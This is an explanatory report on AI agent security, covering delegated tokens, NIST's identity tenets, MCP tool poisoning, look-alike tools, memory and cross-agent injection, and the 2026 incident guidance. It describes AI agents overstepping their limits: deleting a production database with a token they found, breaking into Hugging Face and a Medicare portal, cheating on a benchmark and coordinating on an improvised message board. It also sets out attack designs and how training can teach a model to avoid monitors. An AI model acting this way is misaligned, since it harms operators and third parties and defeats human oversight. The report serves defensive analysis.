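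A safer fix than passing the clerk's own token down the chain would be for each agent to obtain a new, narrower token that names the clerk and every agent so far. Every program that handles the clerk's token is another place to steal it, and that token would give the last agent more access than its part of the job needs. With the narrower tokens, the archive could apply the clerk's regional limit and record the whole chain. The agencies' guide goes some way towards this by saying that agents shouldn't start unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

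Asking the clerk to approve each handover would also help keep her in the chain, but people who see too many prompts from an agent learn to click "allow". NIST compares this likely result to a known attack on logins, in which criminals send a victim repeated approval requests until the victim accepts one. The approval also has to come from a person. Biometric Update notes that the record of consent is worthless if the agent can press the button itself.

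### Stolen tokens, with and without an agent

Salesloft's Drift is a chat assistant that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It used OAuth tokens to send information from these chats to the businesses' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies.

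The attackers used the stolen tokens to send their own queries to Salesforce, so they didn't have to trick the chat assistant. This was ordinary token theft, and the assistant's ability to act on its own mattered very little, because a plain web form with the same connection would have exposed the same data. The case is still often useful in arguments about agent security, because agents need many such connections, and the tokens held by one supplier can give access to the accounts of all its customers.

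NIST likewise says of token theft in general that lost and misused long-lived tokens have caused serious incidents for years. The new factor, it says, is the pressure to get agents running quickly, often with keys left unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent can also find and use such a key itself. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents discovered working credentials during cybersecurity evaluations and shared access information with one another, according to Biometric Update. The agents' ability to act on their own mattered a great deal in that attack, because they did what a human thief would otherwise have done.

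Better tokens would help against both. One method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties a token to a private key. The program signs each request with the key, so a thief who has copied only the token can't produce the signature. In September 2026, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. But a hijacked agent still holds both its token and its key, so DPoP doesn't stop it.

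### What the identity protocols supply

Companies already have standards for most of this. With OAuth, the clerk can let the invoice agent read contracts without giving it her password. She approves the request on a server the company trusts. The server issues a token with a scope, such as "read contracts", and the agent presents this token to the archive. MCP uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth and lets an application verify who has signed in. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives cryptographic identities to running programs, and a companion system, SPIRE, checks a program before issuing its identity.

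| Standard | What it supplies for the invoice agent | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | A token for limited access, without the clerk's password | A basic scope covers a category of data, not one invoice, and the clerk's limits can get lost after several handovers |
| OpenID Connect | Evidence that the clerk signed in | Evidence that she wanted this particular action |
| SPIFFE | Evidence of which program is calling | Whom the program is acting for, and whether outside text has steered it |

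SPIFFE's gap is probably the hardest to close by improving identity standards. An agent's identity describes the program and the machine it runs on. Neither changes when a supplier's hidden instruction enters the context window, so the identity remains valid.

Extensions fill some of the other gaps. OAuth Token Exchange lets the agent act for the clerk under its own name, with both identities on record. Rich Authorization Requests can narrow a broad scope to one action on one item, such as viewing the contract behind invoice 4471. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents, with access narrowing along the way. NIST describes the work on Transaction Tokens as still exploratory. It also lists WIMSE, which extends workload identity across several systems, among the emerging standards.

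Even with a complete set of these standards, someone would have to decide what the agent should be able to do. A company that gives the invoice agent access to one contract at a time will have to let it request access to an amendment that nobody foresaw, and a rule or a person must then grant or refuse the request.

### NIST's project and the ten tenets

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence uses commercial products to build working examples of security standards. In February 2026, it proposed doing this for agents in a draft plan, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and invited comments until 2 April. The project would cover how to identify agents, authorise them, link them to the users they act for, log what they do and track where their data came from. Suggested uses included office assistants,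 security agents and agents that write and release software.

The plan's narrow scope excluded outside agents from untrusted sources, such as a supplier's agent that contacts the company's own. It also excluded retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a model to answer from. The exclusion keeps the project manageable, but EchoLeak used this kind of search step, so a company shouldn't assume that a retrieval assistant has no access problem.

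Several of the paper's questions concerned basics that were still unsettled. Booth and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. They also asked how to determine whether a user may see an answer that combines data from several sources. An employee might have permission to read every document behind an answer, but the combination might reveal something the company meant to keep from her.

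Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the centre received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of work. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them. NIST also decided to add consumer uses, where a business may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password.

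On 27 October 2026, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published ten tenets with two NIST colleagues and one from the research organisation MITRE. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets between them call for:

- an accountable identity for every agent, distinct from the people and systems it works for
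- a traceable link to whoever launched the agent
- delegation of authority to the agent
- minimal access
- temporary access that someone can revoke
- human involvement when the stakes rise
- a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try
- deterministic access decisions, which give the same answer whenever the facts are the same
- a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter

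The tenets are meant to work together, and stopping a confused deputy takes four of them: delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic decisions. If the supplier's hidden text makes the invoice agent request a payment of €50,000, delegation shows that the agent is working for a clerk, and least privilege means that neither of them may release that much. Policy separation keeps the limit outside the model, where the text can't change it, and a deterministic check refuses the request however persuasive the text is. But if the same text makes the agent approve a false invoice for €900, an amount that both the clerk and the agent are allowed to approve, the approval can go through even with all four in place.

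NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten tenets. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example designs built from commercial products. Until then, a company can use the tenets to question a supplier, but a supplier that claims to fully meet all ten is claiming more than NIST thinks is now possible.

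## What risks come from an agent's tools, memory and fellow agents?

Permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do, but not who can try to hijack it. A plain chatbot gets text from its developer and its user. An agent also gets text from the makers of its tools, its own stored notes and other agents, and some of its tools run code that strangers wrote.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an explanation of the values it takes. All of this goes into the model's context window, so whoever runs the server can give the model instructions before the user has asked for anything. Researchers call this tool poisoning.

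A poisoned tool can cause harm without ever running, because the model reads its description in the context window. Suppose the accounts department installs a currency converter whose description says that every email about a payment must also go to a certain "archiving" address. If a clerk then asks the agent to email a supplier about a payment, the model may add that address when it calls the company's own email tool, even though the task doesn't require the converter. The log records an ordinary call to a trusted tool, and the converter doesn't appear in it.

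*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on 20 model configurations, using the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers. The attacks worked 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time on OpenAI's o1-mini. The most successful kind left the user's request in place but changed one detail, such as the recipient. Effective tool descriptions gave a trigger, an action and a plausible reason for the action. When the researchers instead used bare commands from an older injection benchmark, almost none worked on the small model they tested.

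Those models are now old, and the test counted harmful calls that a model requested, without executing them. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, did execute the calls. They connected 18 models to a malicious server and a legitimate one with five tools for files and web requests, and planted a secret in a shared folder. The user's request was always harmless, but the malicious server tried to make the agent read the secret or contact an address that the researchers monitored. They repeated this across 45 attack scenarios and 12 set-ups, nearly all of them frameworks, the code libraries that developers use to build agents.

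The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid trials, with rates ranging from 0.4% on Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% on Amazon Nova Pro. The secret verifiably reached the monitored address in 255 trials, or 2.8% of the total. In many of the other trials counted as successes, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that only recorded the call, so it is unclear whether a real attacker would have obtained anything valuable.

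Results depend heavily on the test. In MCPTox, 70.9% of the attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded, compared with 3.6% in the newer study. The two studies used different attacks and definitions of success, and possibly different versions of the model. A model that uses tools poorly can also look secure because it fails to complete the attacker's task. The best models have made real progress. Every model in MCPTox openly refused fewer than 3% of the attacks, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 trials. Claude Sonnet 5 was less consistent. It failed only ten times, but in four of those it correctly described the attack as a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway.

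The frameworks added almost no protection. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time against eight of them, and 25.3% of the time against a baseline with no framework. The two that did better did so by accident. Pydantic AI does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the scenarios, and AG2 rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Shaikh and Montaruli, who work for the software company Dynatrace, sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected them all. One framework's security policy leaves checking outside input to whoever builds the application, which is defensible only if those developers know about it.

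### Look-alike tools and the postmark-mcp theft

Tool squatting means publishing a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name. It can fool both the developer who installs the tool and the agent. If two connected servers offer tools for the same job, the model chooses between them largely by their descriptions. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for analysing MCP security, reports a test in which a malicious tool claimed that the original was deprecated, and agents switched to it in over 80% of cases. Agents also choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often when there is no outright lie, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a standard description format that avoids persuasive language.

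Better models only partly solve this. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on tools that websites offer to agents. Of five attacks that relied on a tool's wording, three worked less often on the newer models. Two attacks that exploited the protocol itself still worked 94% and 100% of the time.

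The best-documented attack on real users combined a look-alike name with ordinary malicious code. Postmark, a service for sending email, had an MCP server on GitHub but had never published it on npm, a large public registry of software packages, so an impostor was able to take the name there. According to Postmark, the impostor built trust over 15 versions of "postmark-mcp" before adding a backdoor in version 1.0.16. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September 2025 and reports that researchers considered the package the first malicious MCP server found in the wild. The backdoor was a single line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the impostor's server.

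The security company Koi, which discovered the theft, reported 1,500 downloads a week. It guessed that a fifth of these were in active use, and so estimated that 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. These estimates depend mostly on the guess, and Koi sells protection against such packages. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept working.

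The AI model played almost no part in this theft, because the tool added the blind copy after the model had made a normal request. A model fully resistant to prompt injection would have leaked the same emails, and so would a conventional program built on the same package. The case is good evidence that criminals will use MCP packages to reach companies, but it isn't evidence that they use poisoned descriptions.

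### Tools that change after approval

A company that reviewed version 1.0.15 line by line would have found nothing wrong. Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a tool that is made malicious after people have come to trust it. If a company's settings fetch the latest version of a package at every start, the malicious version is installed without anyone deciding to install it. If the tool runs on a remote server, the operator can change it there without the company installing anything. An agent that can use a command line may even download a new package halfway through a task, after the reviewer has approved the agent and its tools, so the reviewer has no chance to check that package.

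Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often tools change by collecting all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed what they advertised while keeping the same identifiers. Most had only rewritten their descriptions, and many of the edits may have been trivial. More worryingly, 370 servers kept their names but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a connected agent can tell a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify existing users of either.

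A server's popularity and its developer's reputation are poor substitutes for a review. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, and the number of weaknesses a scan found in its code. The developer of postmark-mcp would have passed an informal check, since he used his real name and had a long list of legitimate projects.

Nobody has a reliable count of poisoned tools in real use. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for overt hidden instructions and found none. An earlier survey, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), found suspicious tool metadata in 18 listings across four registries, and its examples include a server made deliberately vulnerable for teaching. But *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports tool poisoning on 47 of the 414 live servers it audited in July 2026.

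These studies looked at different servers in different ways, so the gap may be due more to definitions than to what attackers do. Kraishan's count of zero may also be too low, because the scan matched patterns in the text. When Shaikh and Montaruli tried a pattern scanner on their own 45 scenarios, it caught only 20. Overt poisoning is probably rare in the public registry, but subtle poisoning could be more common and have gone unnoticed. The most common serious fault in the census was being open to the network without proper authentication, which affected roughly 7% of the scanned servers after a correction for false alarms.

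### One planted memory, many sessions

A plain chatbot starts each conversation afresh, but an agent with memory searches its stored notes before a new task and loads the relevant ones. An attacker can therefore plant a note that affects the agent long afterwards.

Suppose an invoice contains a claim that head office has already verified the supplier's new bank details. The agent makes no payment that day, but it saves the claim as a note about the supplier. Two months later, another clerk asks it to pay the same supplier. The agent's memory search retrieves the note, which now looks like the company's own knowledge. If all the clerks share one memory store, one invoice can affect all of them. Deleting the invoice doesn't delete the note, and an investigator who reads only the later session will find no text from outside the company.

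The MINJA experiment tested how easily an outsider can plant an entry in an agent's memory. The attacker had no access to the memory store and could only send the agent queries, as any user can. Chu reports that 98.2% of the injections got into memory. An entry causes harm only if the search later finds it and the model acts on it, so this figure doesn't measure how often harm followed.

The poisoned-tool study reports a lower figure that takes the model's actions into account. Its memory-poisoning scenarios used the same two servers and planted secret, and the attack succeeded in 118 of 1,025 trials (11.5%), where success meant that the agent at least made a call for the attacker. The two experiments used different systems, so multiplying their rates wouldn't give a meaningful overall risk.

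A modest success rate is more worrying for an attack on memory than for a single email. The attacker has to plant a note only once, and the attack can then work in any session where the company's staff use the agent and it loads the note. If the note steers the agent in 5% of those sessions, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 independent sessions is about 64%.

Both results come from laboratories. Chu lists a web document corrupting an agent's memory as one of three "production incidents", but describes only what such a document can do and names no victim or date. This example is better read as a plausible threat than as an attack that has happened.

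### When agents believe each other

Companies sometimes divide work between agents for safety. One agent reads suppliers' documents but can't make payments, and another makes payments but never reads anything from outside. Harmful instructions can still pass between them because the agents send each other text. If a contract contains a hidden instruction, the reading agent may copy it into its summary. The payment agent sees only the summary, which comes from another agent inside the company, so it can't tell that the instruction came from outside.

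Experiments suggest that models are especially vulnerable to attacks through other agents. Chhabra and colleagues cite tests by Lupinacci and others in which 94.4% of agents were vulnerable to prompt injection, 83.3% to backdoors in retrieved documents and 100% to attacks that exploited trust between agents. The first two percentages match 17 and 15 out of 18, so "100%" may well mean 18 models. The figures measure how many agents could be compromised, not how often an attack works on each.

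Shaikh and Montaruli measured the second of these, attacks that pass from one agent to another, and found that they succeeded in 16 of 120 trials (13.3%). They tested these attacks only in frameworks that support delegation between agents, and they name AG2, which rarely completed outgoing calls. The rate could be higher in other frameworks. The 13.3% rate is consistent with the 100% figure, because an agent that gives way once in eight attempts is still vulnerable.

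An instruction can also include a request to pass it on to other agents. Researchers have built a laboratory worm that spread this way between AI applications without any user clicks. Whether the text keeps spreading depends on how connected the agents are. If each compromised agent sends the text to k others, and each recipient obeys and forwards it with probability q, then each compromised agent compromises kq others on average. The outbreak tends to grow if kq is above 1, which takes at least eight recipients when q is 13.3%. Real networks are less uniform than this model, and agents that share a model tend to fail together, so a company could see nothing for months and then have many agents compromised at once.

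Failures can spread from one agent to another without a worm. In a fictional example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, a small coordination flaw makes planning, retrieval and execution agents keep handing unclear subtasks to each other. The extra traffic strains the system and some requests fail. Agents then make up results, which the next agents accept as true. In the confusion, one agent selects a malicious tool, whose instructions compromise a second agent and give the attacker access to internal documents.

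Each step in this example is minor, but the damage spreads because no agent checks what it receives, so both invented and malicious results get through. An attacker can also cause the overload deliberately, with inputs that make agents use up computing power or tool calls. The agencies say these processes can move faster than people can monitor them, and split logs make it hard to work out afterwards which agent went wrong.

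### What a software bill of materials misses

Companies can already manage untrustworthy components in ordinary software with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product, usually with the supplier and version of each and how they depend on one another. It may include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend restricting agents to approved tools and versions, and consulting US guidance on SBOMs when buying agents.

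An SBOM would have been useful in the postmark-mcp case, but only after someone else had found the problem. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, identifies version 1.0.16 as malicious. A company with an up-to-date SBOM for its agents could have searched for that version in minutes. But OSV published the entry on 26 September, nine days after the version's release. Until then, the SBOM would have listed the backdoored version as a routine update, a weakness that SBOMs for conventional software share.

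The difference with agents is that their behaviour can change while every listed component stays the same.

| What changes | What an SBOM shows |
|---|---|
| A package moves to a malicious version | The new version number, which is useful once someone has reported it |
| An agent downloads a package during a task | Nothing, if the company compiled the list beforehand |
| The operator of a remote server rewrites a tool description | Nothing |
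| An agent saves a false note about a supplier | Nothing |
| Another agent passes on a hidden instruction | Nothing |

The public MCP registry doesn't store tool descriptions. Kraishan examined 72,606 version records and found no tool definitions, because the registry has no field for them. A company can check last month's description of a tool only if it kept its own copy.

Some researchers want to extend the bill of materials to agents. Chu has released a draft format for an "agent bill of materials", and *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) tests one for MCP servers. A list that included a hash of every tool description would reveal when an operator had rewritten one, but somebody would still have to read the original to check that it wasn't misleading. Hashes are even less useful for memory, which is supposed to change every working day, so an auditor couldn't tell from a new hash whether anyone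 had tampered with it.

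## What happens when an agent causes harm without an attacker?

Unlike the attacks described so far, several of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no attacker. In each, an agent working on a task from its operator met an obstacle, such as a refused login, and found a way around it.

### Neither an attack nor a fault

Security standards mostly deal with adversaries and faults. Access control should keep adversaries out, and monitoring should catch them. Engineers prepare for faults, such as a failed disk or a bug, with backups and testing. Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to remove duplicate invoices, and it deletes a supplier's whole history because that leaves no duplicates. The agent's credentials are genuine and allow deletion, so access control doesn't stop it, and no component has broken down.

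The nearest existing category is the insider, an employee who misuses legitimate access. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* points out that US agencies have published frameworks for managing insider threats. Some of the usual measures, such as narrow permissions and alerts for unusual activity, also work for agents, but vetting and the threat of dismissal don't.

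Responders handle an incident differently depending on whether it was an attack or a fault. After a break-in they lock out the intruder, and after a fault they reproduce the problem and repair it. When an agent causes harm, there may be no intruder, and the same request may end harmlessly when responders run it again. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop discussed this difficulty and warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that works through several connected services.

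Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) argues that frameworks such as NIST's SP 800-61, the main US guidance on incident response, don't adequately address abnormal AI behaviour that nobody can control. It fears that operators who can't tell how far an incident reaches will shut down much more than they need to. NIST may split its planned update of SP 800-61 in two, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

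### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS is a startup whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some subscribers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one customers depend on, and its backups. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

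The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. In an unrelated file, it then found an access token for Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, and used it to delete a storage volume tied to the production data, as VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

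Several ordinary safeguards were missing.

| Missing safeguard | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Keeping secrets out of readable files | The agent found a token that had nothing to do with its task |
| A token limited to one job and one environment | The agent could get from staging into production |
| Confirmation before a destructive command | Railway's interface deleted the volume after a single call |
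| Backups stored apart from the live data | The same call deleted both |

Any one of these safeguards would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller. A tired engineer with that token could have made the same mistake, but an ordinary script would have stopped at the credential mismatch with an error message. The agent's ability to look for another way led it to the token, and that same ability makes it useful when an invoice refers to an unexpected amendment.

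TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane gave more weight to the surrounding systems than to the model's decision. He has a point about the backups, though blaming Railway also suits his company, which had left a powerful token in a file. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* reports that the data was eventually recovered. It also warns that some details come from the chatbot's own report, and Railway's log of the call is much better evidence than that.

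### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the agents were not supposed to have direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the benchmark's solutions.

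Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. They had also taken control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform.

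OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks that the agents couldn't solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they carried on because they had read online that the benchmark also checks how an agent found the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the breach didn't raise their scores.

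In some of their reasoning, the agents described the attack on Hugging Face as probably unauthorised. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says the models had no malicious intent and were only pursuing the test. That may be true, but it does little to help Hugging Face, whose servers they broke into.

These agents had been told to hack something and had fewer safeguards than the public versions, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an invoice agent would break into another company. The more relevant finding is that agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. A company can give its own agents an acceptable way to stop, such as reporting that they lack access, and check that they use it.

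The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it without OpenAI's help and disclosed it on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July started an investigation that linked the alert to the intrusion the next day. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been.

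OpenAI could have found out much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

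### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme, and the government agency Services Australia runs it. In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent the much more ordinary task of researching public spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Like the agents in the Hugging Face incident, it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

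The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but the notification was a bigger failure than the access itself.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
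|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard | 92 |
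| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia also contributed to the delay, since it hadn't detected the breach itself and didn't read the email for about a day and a half. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look at why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

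Such delays can lead to the loss of evidence, because organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, according to the co-founder of Mitiga in TechRadar. On that schedule, records from 19 June would have been deleted on 17 September, a week after OpenAI's email. He lists other slow cases from 2026, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies.

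The legal position in Australia was as unclear as the security category. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and that the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation doesn't establish that no crime occurred. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they could decide whether to notify anyone, and that they would welcome a law requiring notification. The government plans to introduce such a law in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

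### The Key Practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the "Key Practices", a voluntary guide with ten practices for handling incidents that AI agents cause while developers train or test them. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, though companies that deploy agents can apply it too, according to the National Law Review. CISA singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased and had reduced safeguards.

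| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond. | Least privilege, strict limits on network access, drills, a risk assessment before each start |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and secure the monitors. | A defined boundary for each agent, logs that it can't alter |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Contain and shut down the activity. | Saving rejected tool calls, pausing similar agents, revoking credentials |
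| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting. | Replaying the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. | Giving affected organisations timelines and transcripts |

Much of this is familiar from ordinary incident response, but the agencies also say operators should design controls on the unusual assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in them. Their recovery advice, which is also specific to AI, is that operators shouldn't respond to an incident during training in a way that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect next time. For example, a developer who penalises a model only when a monitor catches it may train the model to avoid the monitor.

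The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to limit the task or maintain human oversight. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

The PocketOS deletion appears to fit the definition, since an agent given a task in staging is implicitly barred from deleting live data. Harm outside computer security can also count, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised use of physical equipment. A cybersecurity incident targets a system or its data, whereas a control incident is one where the AI system is the source. The Medicare breach was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Services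 Australia.

### Where prompt injection fits

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. If the invoice agent deletes a ledger because it went beyond its task, the deletion is a control incident. If a supplier's hidden text makes the agent delete the same ledger, the agencies treat the deletion as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident.

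This distinction is hard to apply in the first hours. An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, argues that investigators at that point have an identity, its permissions and a log, but usually can't tell what caused the agent's action. Lebanon24's *American warning: what if AI gets out of control?*, an article in Arabic, relays his argument from a piece that BeyondTrust sponsored in the trade publication BleepingComputer.

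Companies still have guidance on injection despite the exclusion. An attacker who uses hidden text to steal data or delete a ledger has targeted a system, so the event is still a cybersecurity incident. NIST already covers the response to such incidents in SP 800-61, which Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues revised last year as *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), and the Key Practices build on it. The practical weakness is detection. Participants at NIST's workshop warned that conventional monitoring may miss prompt injection altogether.

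In either case, a company can first stop the agent, revoke its credentials and save the context window, which may contain the hidden text. It can classify the event later. But anyone who counts only control incidents will undercount the harm that agents do.

### Third parties and the identity layer

In TechRadar, the co-founder of Mitiga, which sells incident-response services, makes two further complaints about the Key Practices. One is that the agencies wrote for agent developers and neglected the organisations that agents harm. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

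He is right about the intended readers, but the practices do mention outsiders. Practice 8 calls for notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that weren't its final target. An affected organisation can also use ordinary incident-response guidance, since, as he says, the event is an intrusion from its point of view. The more serious limit is that the practices are voluntary. OpenAI eventually notified Services Australia, but a voluntary practice couldn't have forced it to do so sooner.

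He also complains that the agencies recommend monitoring the model, the surrounding program, the host machine and the network, but don't list identity as a separate layer. This omission matters for companies that use agents hosted by a supplier, because they can see which account opened a file even though they can't see inside the model or its host machine. PocketOS's agent used a genuine token, so the token's unusual use would have been one of the few visible signs that something was wrong.

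The agencies did address identity. They call for least privilege and for revoking credentials after an incident, and ExecutiveGov notes that they refer to NIST's report on protecting identity tokens. BeyondTrust's expert considers identity the strongest part of the document, although the word rarely appears in it. Both men work for companies that sell security services, and they disagree partly because one looked at the list of monitoring layers and the other at the access controls.

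### How common are such incidents?

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, found that 65% of enterprises had experienced at least one agent-related incident, according to IT Brew. The incidents exposed data, disrupted operations and caused financial losses. IT Brew doesn't give the sample size, the period or how the CSA chose its respondents. "Agent-related" also appears to include both attacks and actions that agents took without instructions, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents cause harm on their own.

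The 65% may come from an April 2026 CSA survey report that TechInformed mentions. Token Security, which commissioned that report, sells identity security for agents and would benefit from a high number. The figure is also surprisingly high compared with McKinsey's finding that 40% of respondents at large organisations were scaling agents. The two figures could both be right, since pilots can cause incidents too, but the CSA's respondents may well have used agents more than most. The 65% is therefore not a reliable estimate for all companies.

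Developers' own counts look much lower. One AI developer reported six incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, according to Lebanon24, or about one in 23,500. That rate could still fit with a high share of companies having had an incident. If every run carried the same independent risk, a company would have about a 65% chance of at least one incident after 25,000 runs, which a busy agent could reach in months. This isn't an estimate of companies' actual risk, because evaluation runs use different tasks and safeguards from office work, and the developer could count only the incidents it had found.

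## Which defences hold up, and can an auditor test them?

Model-side defences, such as training, instruction hierarchies and injection filters, are meant to make an agent's model less likely to request a harmful action. Outside limits, such as permission checks, sandboxes and network restrictions, restrict what the agent can do, whatever its model requests. The invoice agent's €20,000 limit is a model-side defence if it is only in the standing instructions, and an outside limit if the payment system enforces it.

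Limits set outside the agent also help when there is no attacker. A token restricted to staging would have saved PocketOS's database, but an injection filter would not have helped because there was no injection.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

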